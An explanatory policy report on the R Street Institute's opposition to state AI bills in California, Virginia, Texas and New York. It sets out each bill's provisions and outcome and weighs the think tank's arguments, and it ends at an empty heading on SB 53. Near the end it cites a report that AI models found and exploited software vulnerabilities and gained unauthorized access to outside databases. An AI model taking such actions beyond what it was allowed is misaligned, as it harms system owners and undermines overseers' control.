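# The R Street Institute on State AI Bills after SB 1047: Texas, Virginia, New York and California

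## What is the R Street Institute, and what did states propose after SB 1047?

The R Street Institute is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that argues for free markets and limited government. It works on subjects including insurance, criminal justice and energy, and since 2024 it has persistently opposed state laws on artificial intelligence. It opposed California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and also opposed the bills that followed in Virginia, Texas, New York and California.

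Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded R Street in June 2012. Its mission, according to the R Street Institute's *About R Street*, is "to support free markets and limited, effective government". It began with five employees and $700,000 a year. By 2025 it had about 80 staff and revenue of around $15 million, roughly half from foundations and half from corporations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Eli Lehrer* (2025), a profile of R Street's president. R Street accepts no government funding, and its site links to its audited accounts and to its tax filings for every year since 2012. US law lets a charity of this type keep donors' names out of the public copies of those filings. The About page names no corporate donors, so it doesn't show whether they include AI developers. Some foundation grants can be traced through the funder, such as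 the $1.25 million in general support from March 2024 listed on the Hewlett Foundation's grant page, *R Street Institute*. The R Street Institute's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that no research organization is entirely free of outside influence, and points to the institute's internal procedures for choosing research topics and endorsing bills. R Street also has staff in several states who testify before legislatures and build coalitions to pass or defeat bills.

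Adam Thierer, a resident senior fellow, is R Street's main voice on AI. He joined in 2022 after twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. His biography, the R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer*, also lists posts at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. Steven Greenhut, R Street's Western region director, covers California in newspaper and magazine columns. His columns in *The American Spectator* carry a note that his political views are his own, so they are better evidence of how R Street's people argue than of the institute's formal positions.

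Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, thinks people should be free to build and try new technology by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict it should have to point to a real harm. A commentator excerpted in the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* described the exception he allows as a technology that poses "a concrete, near-term threat"; otherwise experiments go ahead and the law deals with specific abuses. For AI, Thierer distinguishes between what a system can do and what people do with it. In the R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, which he wrote the day after the SB 1047 veto, he argued that regulation "should not bottle up underlying system capabilities" and should address real-world outputs and performance. For the rest, he relies on the courts and the agencies that already regulate cars, drugs and aircraft.

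Lawyers call this a choice between ex ante and ex post rules. An ex ante rule imposes a duty before anyone has been harmed, as when a city inspects a restaurant's kitchen before it serves its first meal. An ex post rule imposes a penalty or allows a lawsuit after the harm, as when a diner gets food poisoning and sues. Most restaurants are subject to both. Thierer leans heavily toward ex post rules, but he also cites the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, as one of the regulators that already cover AI well enough. He adds that such agencies may sometimes be too aggressive. He objects most sharply to ex ante rules that apply to AI as such, whatever people use it for.

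### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a rule of that sort for the largest models, and the Legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. It targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws define by the computing power or money used to train them.

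Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm". The bill's examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight. The developer could not release the model if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

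The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that is about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve later changes to the thresholds. Developers would judge the risk themselves, with no licensing system, and be held liable afterward if they had been careless.

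R Street joined several tech groups in a letter urging Newsom to veto SB 1047. The letter, which Greenhut quoted in the R Street Institute's *Lawmakers think they are smart enough to control AI*, called the harms "theoretical" and said nobody had yet used a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks) to cause a mass-casualty event. Greenhut himself questioned lawmakers' competence. He recalled legislators in another state looking bewildered by the vaping devices they were considering taxing and regulating, and asked how many California legislators truly understood the far more complex AI models for which they wanted to require a "kill switch". He was wrong to say that amendments had removed provisions that could expose AI firms to lawsuits by the attorney general; the bill as passed has a section authorizing those suits.

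The letter's factual point was correct in 2024, but the bill was written for models at least as large as any then on the market, and a clean record for smaller models is weak evidence about models that size. Supporters made roughly the same argument. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, responded to the veto by saying that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly".

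Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His main reason, given in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill picked out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, and that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

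R Street's writers were delighted by Newsom's veto of SB 1047. "Policy pragmatism prevailed," Thierer wrote, and Greenhut, in *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, told readers they "should all be relieved". But Newsom agreed with them less than this suggests. He also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that it should adopt proactive guardrails, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. Thierer quoted him as saying that AI policy must be "led by experts" and "rooted in science and fact", but in the veto message those words describe work that federal and state agencies were already doing, some of it on frontier risks. Newsom did insist on empirical evidence, and Thierer agrees with him on that. However, Newsom was rejecting one trigger for regulation, the size of the model, and he accepted that some rules should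 apply before harm occurs.

### Two kinds of bill

Thierer wrote that states would probably turn next to bills modeled on a law Colorado had passed in May 2024, and he hoped they would leave frontier models to the federal government. Virginia and Texas did consider bills like Colorado's, but New York and California enacted frontier-model laws in 2025, contrary to his hopes.

The Colorado model governs AI that helps to make consequential decisions, meaning those with a serious effect on a person's access to something such as a job, a loan, housing, schooling or health care. An AI system is high-risk if it plays a substantial part in such a decision. The model is meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment or effect that results from the use of an AI system. It places duties on both the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it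 on customers, applicants or employees. If a hospital buys software to rank job applicants, the vendor is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. Bills of this kind often require an impact assessment before or during the system's use. This is a written review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards.

Colorado's SB 24-205 required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to run risk-management programs and carry out impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he was "concerned about the impact this law may have on an industry" that he credited with critical advances, and he has called on Congress for a federal approach that would limit differing state burdens. In August 2025 legislators moved the law's start date from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid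 Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, sued over the law in April 2026. On May 14, 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) described as narrower and more practical. The new law still covers consequential decisions, but it moves away from risk programs and impact assessments toward notices, record-keeping and rights for the people affected, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*.

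The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and as of early December 2026 the debate has moved to the attorney general's draft rules. His office has told businesses that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise is not binding. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two allied organizations asked for stronger rules in the same round of comments.

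*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) noted in November that Colorado's original law never took effect. Because no company there has yet had to comply with such a law, nobody has measured what it costs companies in practice or how much discrimination it prevents. That lack of evidence affects everything R Street has said about bills modeled on it. Colorado's legislators did replace the parts Thierer had singled out, which gives his position some support.

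New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 apply to companies that train frontier models and address catastrophic risks, not hiring or lending. Wiener also wrote SB 53, after a working group convened by Newsom had reported on how to regulate such models. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold from SB 1047 and put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), still called it "much narrower than its predecessor". It relies on publication and incident reports, and drops the shutdown and audit requirements.

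Texas is harder to classify because its bill started out similar to Colorado's, but legislators rewrote it so thoroughly that the enacted law has a different main duty.

| Bill | Sponsor | Target | Main duty | R Street's stance | Outcome | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 2094 | Del. Michelle Maldonado | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination; impact assessments by deployers | Opposed | Gov. Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025 | Never |
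| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (HB 1709, then HB 149) | Rep. Giovanni Capriglione | At first, high-risk AI systems; as enacted, certain harmful uses of AI | At first, much as in Virginia; as enacted, bans on intentional misuse, including unlawful discrimination | Opposed the first version | Gov. Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Sen. Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Objected | Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
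| California SB 53 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Developers of frontier models, above all the largest | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days | Objected | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | January 1, 2026 |

Thierer also objects to the number of differing state bills, whatever any one of them contains. In the R Street Institute's *Don’t let the states derail America’s AI revolution* (2025), he counted nearly 900 AI measures under consideration less than three months into the year, most of them in the states. Critics call the result a patchwork, meaning many differing state laws that bind the same national product. Thierer would prefer preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Failing that, he would accept a moratorium, a federal ban on enforcing state AI rules for a set number of years. The R Street Institute says it originated the moratorium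 idea.

Greenhut worries more about California alone. In *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now* (2025), Greenhut argued that the state's market is so large that its technology rules become national ones whether or not other states copy them.

Both men favor some state action on AI. Greenhut called the safeguards in SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, "mostly reasonable". Thierer has praised Utah's AI "Learning Laboratory Program", which is partly a regulatory sandbox that lets companies test products for a limited time with some rules relaxed. Texas also included a sandbox in its final act.

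## Why did R Street oppose the Virginia and Texas bills on high-risk AI?

R Street's writers opposed both bills mainly because companies would have had to write assessments and disclosures before any harm occurred, to prevent discrimination that was already illegal.

### What Virginia's HB 2094 required

Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, and lets the score decide who gets a loan. The software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), as passed, would have required both to take reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer would have had to give the bank documents on the software's intended uses, known limitations and testing, and on what it had done to reduce the risk of discrimination.

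The bank could not have used the software until it had a risk-management program and a finished impact assessment. The assessment would have had to cover the input data, the scores, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the bank's plans for monitoring. The bank would have had to repeat it before relying on a significant update, and keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the software. It would also have had to tell applicants that they were dealing with an AI system and explain in plain language what the system measured. If it refused a loan because of personal data that the applicant had not supplied directly, such as a credit file, it would have had to give the applicant the main reasons, a chance to correct errors, and an appeal to a human reviewer where practicable.

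Only the attorney general could have sued. The penalty was up to $1,000 per violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 for a willful one, plus legal costs. A bank would have paid very little for a single missing assessment, but up to $5 million if a court had counted 500 applicants as 500 willful violations. A company that discovered its own violation would have had a defense if it fixed the problem within 45 days, dealt with any harm and notified the attorney general. If the attorney general found a fixable violation first, he could have chosen whether to offer the company 45 days to correct it.

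The bill covered less than this example suggests. It applied only when the deployer used the system's output without human review or without meaningful human consideration, so it would not have covered a bank whose loan officers seriously weighed each score. It also treated banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders as compliant if they were subject to a regulator's published guidance on such AI. Many banks might therefore have been entirely exempt from the new duties, while an online lender not backed by a bank would not have been.

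Existing law gives the loan applicant a good deal of protection. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, whether a person or a program makes the decision. It also entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons and lets them sue. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them dispute errors in their credit reports. HB 2094 would not have outlawed any new kind of discrimination, because it defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact. It would mostly have added advance work and information: the developer's documents, the impact assessment, the notice that AI was involved, and the appeal.

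Those additions matter because a rejected applicant sees only her own result. She can't tell whether the software turned down women more often than men with the same finances, so she may never suspect discrimination, let alone prove it.

### R Street's case against the bill

Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, told a House subcommittee on January 27, 2025 that any algorithmic discrimination was "already flatly illegal" under state and federal civil rights law. That is right under the bill's own definition, but it doesn't address how anyone would detect such discrimination, which is what HB 2094 was mostly about. Thierer accepted that legislators might need to modify existing laws to cover algorithmic systems. He also preferred two narrower Virginia bills, one on AI fraud and one requiring labels on AI-generated content, though he was lukewarm about both.

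Thierer also called the bill's terms open-ended, naming "consequential decisions", "substantial factors" and "high-risk". The bill defined all three, and listed nine areas in which a decision could be consequential, from parole to insurance. But it was still somewhat vague about, for example, how much thought a loan officer had to give a score before that counted as "meaningful consideration". A bank would have wanted a lawyer's answer, since the whole bill depended on this. Thierer's other example, language about releasing only products that are "in the public interest", doesn't match the bill that passed, which used the phrase in its exemptions, not as a condition of release.

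Thierer's most serious charge was that developers would have to wait for officials to interpret these terms in "a highly politicized permitting process". The bill that passed required no permit. Companies wrote and kept their own assessments, and handed them over if the attorney general asked during an investigation. The version that a committee of the Virginia General Assembly proposed on the day Thierer testified required no permit either, but it came a little closer, because a deployer could claim a legal presumption of reasonable care only if an auditor from the attorney general's list had examined the system. Legislators later removed the audits. Thierer also mentioned duties on "distributors", a category in neither version, so he was probably describing the bill as its sponsor first introduced it. He had good reason to call HB 2094 an ex ante rule, since no deployer could start without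 an assessment, but writing an assessment is very different from waiting for the state's permission.

Thierer's argument about small firms is stronger. HB 2094 had no exemption for small businesses, so a lender with twenty employees would have had to do the same kind of assessment as a national one. Legislators had reduced the burden somewhat by letting one assessment cover several similar systems, accepting assessments written for other laws, and presuming that a company complied if it followed a recognized standard, such as the federal government's voluntary framework for AI risk. These provisions would have helped companies that already had compliance staff the most.

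Nobody knows what compliance would have cost businesses. Thierer fairly pointed out that no agency had studied this, but he offered no estimate of his own. He did cite a state estimate that enforcement would need two lawyers and an investigator at $425,475 a year, and he predicted that the number would grow. The state would have paid this amount, which is about $142,000 a position and roughly five cents per Virginian.

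Much of the testimony was about Europe. Thierer argued that HB 2094 copied an approach that had "decimated" European technology, citing the fact that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American and only two European. The count shows that Europe is behind, but not why. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google were already very large when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and the EU's AI Act entered into force only in August 2024. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which Thierer cites, attributes Europe's lag partly to regulation, but also to fragmented national markets and a shortage of capital for growing companies. European rules may well have made matters worse, especially for small firms, but to show that, Thierer would need to compare similar companies with and without the rules.

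He pointed to Utah's Learning Laboratory and sandbox, where companies and the state work out together how to govern new products, as a better model. Utah and other states have also reviewed which existing powers already cover AI. This approach is cheaper for companies, and officials may learn from it. It does less for the rejected borrower, because a lender that never joins the program doesn't have to test or disclose anything under it. Utah also has mandates, and Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* lists it with California and Colorado among states that have placed obligations on AI developers and deployers.

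In the R Street Institute's *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025), Thierer and his colleague Robert Melvin asked Governor Youngkin on February 20 to veto the bill. They repeated most of the testimony, leaving out the point about the permitting process, and added that the bill conflicted with President Trump's January order on AI and Vice President Vance's February speech against "excessive regulation". They also warned that the bill failed to limit "frivolous litigation", and noted that the EU had just abandoned its own AI liability directive. This argument about litigation was their weakest, because the bill that passed let only the attorney general enforce it and expressly created no private right to sue, whereas the European proposal aimed to make private claims easier.

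### The veto, and the critics on the other side

Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on March 24, 2025. *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (Andrews, 2025) quotes passages in which he gave two of R Street's reasons, that existing laws already covered discrimination, privacy and libel, and that the bill put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups". He also predicted lost jobs and investment. He could have made these arguments without R Street. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had also urged a veto and made the small-business argument, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). Youngkin also mentioned his administration's safeguards for the state government's use of AI, which R Street had not.

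He could have sent the bill back with amendments instead of vetoing it. Overriding the veto required a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but the bill had passed by two votes in the Senate and four in the House.

Privacy and consumer groups, by contrast, thought the bill was too weak. In a February 16 letter, *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America asked senators to vote no unless they strengthened it. They wanted a ban on discriminatory AI tools, a right for injured consumers to sue, and protection for workers, whom the bill's definition of "consumer" seemed to leave out. They also objected to the presumptions of reasonable care, the broad exemptions, and the definitions that let a company avoid the bill's requirements by adding human review. After the veto, EPIC's Kara Williams told Andrews that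 the group was "pleased to see it vetoed". Consumer Reports criticized the bill on similar grounds.

R Street and EPIC could both be partly right. A small lender might have paid a lawyer to find out whether the bill covered it, then learned that a quick human check would exempt it. The bill would then have imposed a cost while providing little protection.

The bill's sponsor, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, told a public radio program just before the veto that she was prepared to reintroduce it in 2026.

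### Texas drops the Colorado model

According to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025), Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, wanted his Texas Responsible AI Governance Act to be "a red state model" for others. His first draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, went further than Virginia's bill. It counted a system as high-risk if its output was merely a contributing factor in a consequential decision, and it extended the definition of such decisions to cover food, water and electricity. It would also have required deployers to complete an impact assessment twice a year.

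Thierer and 23 others, mostly from free-market groups, signed an open letter against the draft, which R Street published as *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. They said the draft gave open-source projects too little protection and would drive away investment and hurt small businesses in particular, to the benefit of "Big Tech". They recommended Utah's approach instead. But the draft exempted small businesses as federally defined, which in some industries include firms with hundreds of employees, so its duties could not have fallen directly on the companies the signatories were most worried about. Large customers might still have passed some of the paperwork on to small suppliers, but the signatories didn't make that argument or mention the exemption.

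Capriglione filed a revised version, HB 1709, just before Christmas 2024, as Meyer reported in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (2025). The text in LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB1709 Compare Versions* (2025) is milder than the draft. It requires impact assessments once a year, covers a system only if its output weighs more than any other factor in the decision, and excludes many open-source developers. R Street's comparison with Europe fits HB 1709 better than Virginia's bill, because HB 1709's ban on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" follows the EU's AI Act almost word for word.

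In March 2025 Capriglione gave up on HB 1709 and filed HB 149. Pluribus News attributed the change to criticism from business and free-market groups, of which R Street is one of many. The table compares HB 1709 with HB 149 as filed on March 14 and as Governor Abbott signed it on June 22.

| | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | HB 149 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Ban on intentional unlawful discrimination | Ban on intentional unlawful discrimination |
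| Impact assessments | Yearly, and after major changes | None | None |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Political viewpoints | No rule | Ban on AI that discriminates by viewpoint, including in content moderation | No rule |
| Consumer's right to appeal an AI decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to correct a violation | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Usual fine for failing to correct one | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |

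The biggest difference between HB 1709 and the signed law is the intent standard. Suppose a lender's software favors applicants with unbroken work histories and so turns down more women. HB 1709 would have required the lender to look for that effect and take reasonable care to prevent it. The signed law, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, requires the attorney general to show that someone developed or used the software with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and the unequal result is not sufficient proof by itself. A federally insured bank that follows banking law counts as compliant anyway. The ban covers only discrimination that other laws already prohibit, so it adds little beyond new fines. Thierer had argued for something similar in Virginia, where he wanted the state to rely on its existing civil rights laws.

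The act also bans building or using AI systems with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, and it bans systems whose sole purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or personal traits and treating them unfairly as a result. Government bodies and health care providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

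Some of the paperwork remains. If a consumer complains through the attorney general's website, the attorney general may demand that the company describe the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. HB 1709's impact assessments would have contained largely the same information. The company now has to produce it only after a complaint, but a careful company will probably keep such records in advance.

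The sandbox lets companies test AI products for up to 36 months without the usual state licenses, although the act's bans still apply to them. MultiState compared it to Utah's program. So the coalition got much of what it had asked for, but HB 149 lacks the small-business exemption that was in the draft the coalition opposed.

### "Commerce and speech"

After the Texas House gave the bill final approval on May 30, Thierer told Pluribus News that it had improved but "still represents excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech", and that Congress should handle these matters anyway. He predicted a court challenge. R Street reproduced the comment on its site under the title *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*.

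The speech objection had been strongest in March. HB 149 as filed would have barred online services from using AI to remove, restrict or demonetize users because of their political speech. NetChoice, a trade association for online companies, objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Texas HB 149* that the clause revived HB 20, an earlier Texas law that had limited content moderation by social media companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the dispute over HB 20 back to a lower court, but the majority wrote that a platform's choices about which posts to show are protected expression. Americans for Prosperity (2025), which had also signed the coalition letter, warned that the clause invited a lawsuit.

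Legislators had already removed the clause from the version that the Texas House passed on April 23, more than a month before Thierer's comment. They replaced it with a ban on building or using AI with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights. The ban hardly affects content moderation, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private websites. NetChoice had also feared that developers would be liable when users prompted a system into producing something illegal. Under the signed act, a defendant is not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way.

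Some limits on speech remain, such as the ban on chatbots that intentionally encourage self-harm, and someone could still challenge them. Thierer didn't tell Pluribus News which provisions he had in mind. Most of the surviving provisions target harmful uses of AI, as he has said regulation should, so his preference for federal rules may explain more of his opposition than the act's content does.

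Abbott was hesitant too. In the message he attached to the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he wrote that he was signing it because it was unclear what the final federal law on state AI rules would be. He added that if Congress barred states from enforcing their AI rules, he would tell agencies to protect the state's federal funding.

The act took effect on January 1, 2026, but the legislature gave the attorney general until September 1 to put the complaint form online. He can use his power under the act to demand information only after receiving a complaint through that form, so that power could be delayed by up to eight months. He must also give a company 60 days' notice before suing. If he opened the form on the last permitted day, the earliest lawsuit resulting from a complaint made through it would be at the end of October 2026.

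## What did R Street object to in New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53?

R Street opposed New York's RAISE Act in a detailed joint letter in May 2025, but it said very little about California's SB 53. New York's legislators and Governor Kathy Hochul later removed or softened most of the provisions that R Street and its allies criticized. Some of their other complaints were about things the bill never contained.

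### The RAISE Act and the letter against it

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) on March 27, 2025. It covered "large developers", meaning companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Before releasing a model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with sensitive parts redacted, and put safeguards in place against "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model committing a serious crime with little human involvement. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and let employees warn of dangers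 without retaliation.

On May 12, R Street and seven other organizations, most of them tech trade associations, sent legislative leaders a letter, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute signed as an individual. The table shows what happened to the main provisions they criticized. Hochul signed the June bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and signed the amendments that produced the final text on March 27, 2026.

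| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Required | None | None |
| State approval before release | None | None | None |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm through misuse by others | Counts if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Counts only if foreseeable and preventable, with the developer a substantial factor | No separate test; California's definition of catastrophic risk applies |
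| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5%, then 15%, of the computing cost of training | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Threshold for the main duties | $100 million spent on training | $100 million spent on training | $500 million in annual revenue |

The complaint about audits was accurate, and legislators removed the audit requirement entirely. But the signatories overstated the obstacle when they listed the audit among the hurdles a model would face before release. An auditor would have checked a company's compliance once a year, and the company could have released new models between audits. Without the audit, the public has to rely more on a developer's own account of whether it follows its protocol.

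The signatories also warned that the bill was "potentially requiring affirmative approval" before a developer could release or significantly update a model. No version of the bill required such approval. Thierer had wrongly made a similar claim about permits in Virginia. The closest provision in New York was a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could have gone to court if she disagreed. The ban might still have delayed some releases, since a careful company would have wanted good evidence before releasing a model. The final act drops the ban, and developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before release, according to the privacy association IAPP.

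### Misuse, fines and start-ups

Suppose a terrorist group uses a company's chatbot to help make a nerve agent that injures 100 people. The signatories compared holding the developer liable to blaming a carmaker for every accident. The bill was narrower than that, because the attorney general would have had to show that the developer broke a duty, for instance by leaving out appropriate safeguards. That is more like suing a carmaker over faulty brakes. However, "substantially easier" was a loose test for a general-purpose tool, since a good chemistry tutor makes many things easier.

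The New York State Senate's June version of the bill largely fixed this. It held a developer responsible for an attack only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable design or security measures could have prevented or limited the harm. Legislators also ruled out private lawsuits under the act. The final act mostly penalizes failures to publish, report and follow a safety plan, so the developer's responsibility for the attack itself is rarely at issue.

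The signatories were right that the first version tied fines to spending on computing. A developer that had spent $1 billion on training could have been fined $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The June caps helped the biggest spenders most, but they raised the maximum fines for companies that had spent less than $200 million. For a company that had spent $100 million, the maximum for a first violation rose from $5 million to $10 million. The final caps are lower for everyone. The letter's claim that the bill also tied fines to "personnel headcount" is misleading. The bill set a penalty of up to $10,000 for each employee against whom a company had retaliated, payable to that employee, so a company of any size that retaliated against nobody would have owed nothing under this provision.

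The letter's argument about start-ups doesn't match the bill's scope well. The signatories pointed to more than 2,000 AI start-ups in New York, including 35 "unicorns" (private companies worth over $1 billion), and to more than $17 billion in funding, an average of about $8.5 million per start-up. Even if the unicorns had raised all of it, they would have averaged about $490 million, and a company with that much funding would have had to spend a fifth of it on training frontier models before the bill applied. The letter's examples were start-ups working on drug discovery, teaching and city planning. A company doing such work with a small specialized model, or on top of another company's model, would have been far below the threshold.

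The 2025 versions would have covered a start-up that raised billions of dollars to train a frontier model. The final act is easier on such a company because, as BillTrack50 summarizes it, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish reports on new models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A revenue threshold protects start-ups well, but it could exempt a company with a very dangerous model and few paying customers.

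Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if the large developers whose models they use released them later or charged more. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another free-market think tank, used several AI models to estimate how many hours compliance with the RAISE Act would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours at first, and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. AEI took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law was. These figures are guesses by AI models rather than company records, but at $300 an hour, even 2,810 hours would cost about $840,000, less than one percent of the $100 million a company had to spend on training before the 2025 versions applied to it.

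### Empire AI and the other states

The signatories said the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project that New York's universities share for research, and asked why the state would exempt any model if such models were inherently dangerous. Neither 2025 text names Empire AI, but both exempt accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research, which probably has much the same effect. The signatories were right that a university's model could be as dangerous as a company's of the same size. But the exemption made little difference, because no university had come close to spending $100 million on training frontier models, and it doesn't imply that the state considers the largest commercial models safe.

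Their complaint about effects beyond New York was stronger. The bill's first version had no territorial limit. The June version applied only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, but that limit excluded hardly anyone. Project DISCO, a blog run by one of the letter's signatories, pointed out that the bill still reached any frontier model made available to New Yorkers. A developer in San Francisco would have had to comply or keep its model out of New York.

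The letter also warned that New York's rules would conflict with those of other states, a concern that Hochul's amendments addressed. New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while California usually allows 15 days, so a company that operates in both states must meet the shorter deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, called some of New York's other provisions "a marked departure" from California's law. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, which could make the two states' requirements diverge again.

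The signatories' broadest objection was that the bill was premature and its benefits "speculative". They preferred rules against specific misuse, more safety research, and enforcement of existing law. It was reasonable to ask for better evidence in May 2025, and there is more now. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that models had since found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Those incidents fall well short of 100 deaths, but they make it harder to call the risks theoretical.

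It is unclear how much the letter influenced the changes. Legislators dropped the audits within about a month of receiving it, but R Street was one of several groups asking them to. Hochul explained the changes in her signing memo by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her reason is close to R Street's usual complaint about vague terms.

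R Street remained critical after the changes. In 2026, it and the American Consumer Institute, another free-market group, published *The AI Terrible Ten*, a ranking of the worst state AI policies that put frontier safety laws seventh. The ranking used the RAISE Act as its example rather than SB 53, although California's law came first and New York's now largely copies it. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, from March 2026, criticized both states' laws, mainly on the ground that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks.

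### What SB 53 requires

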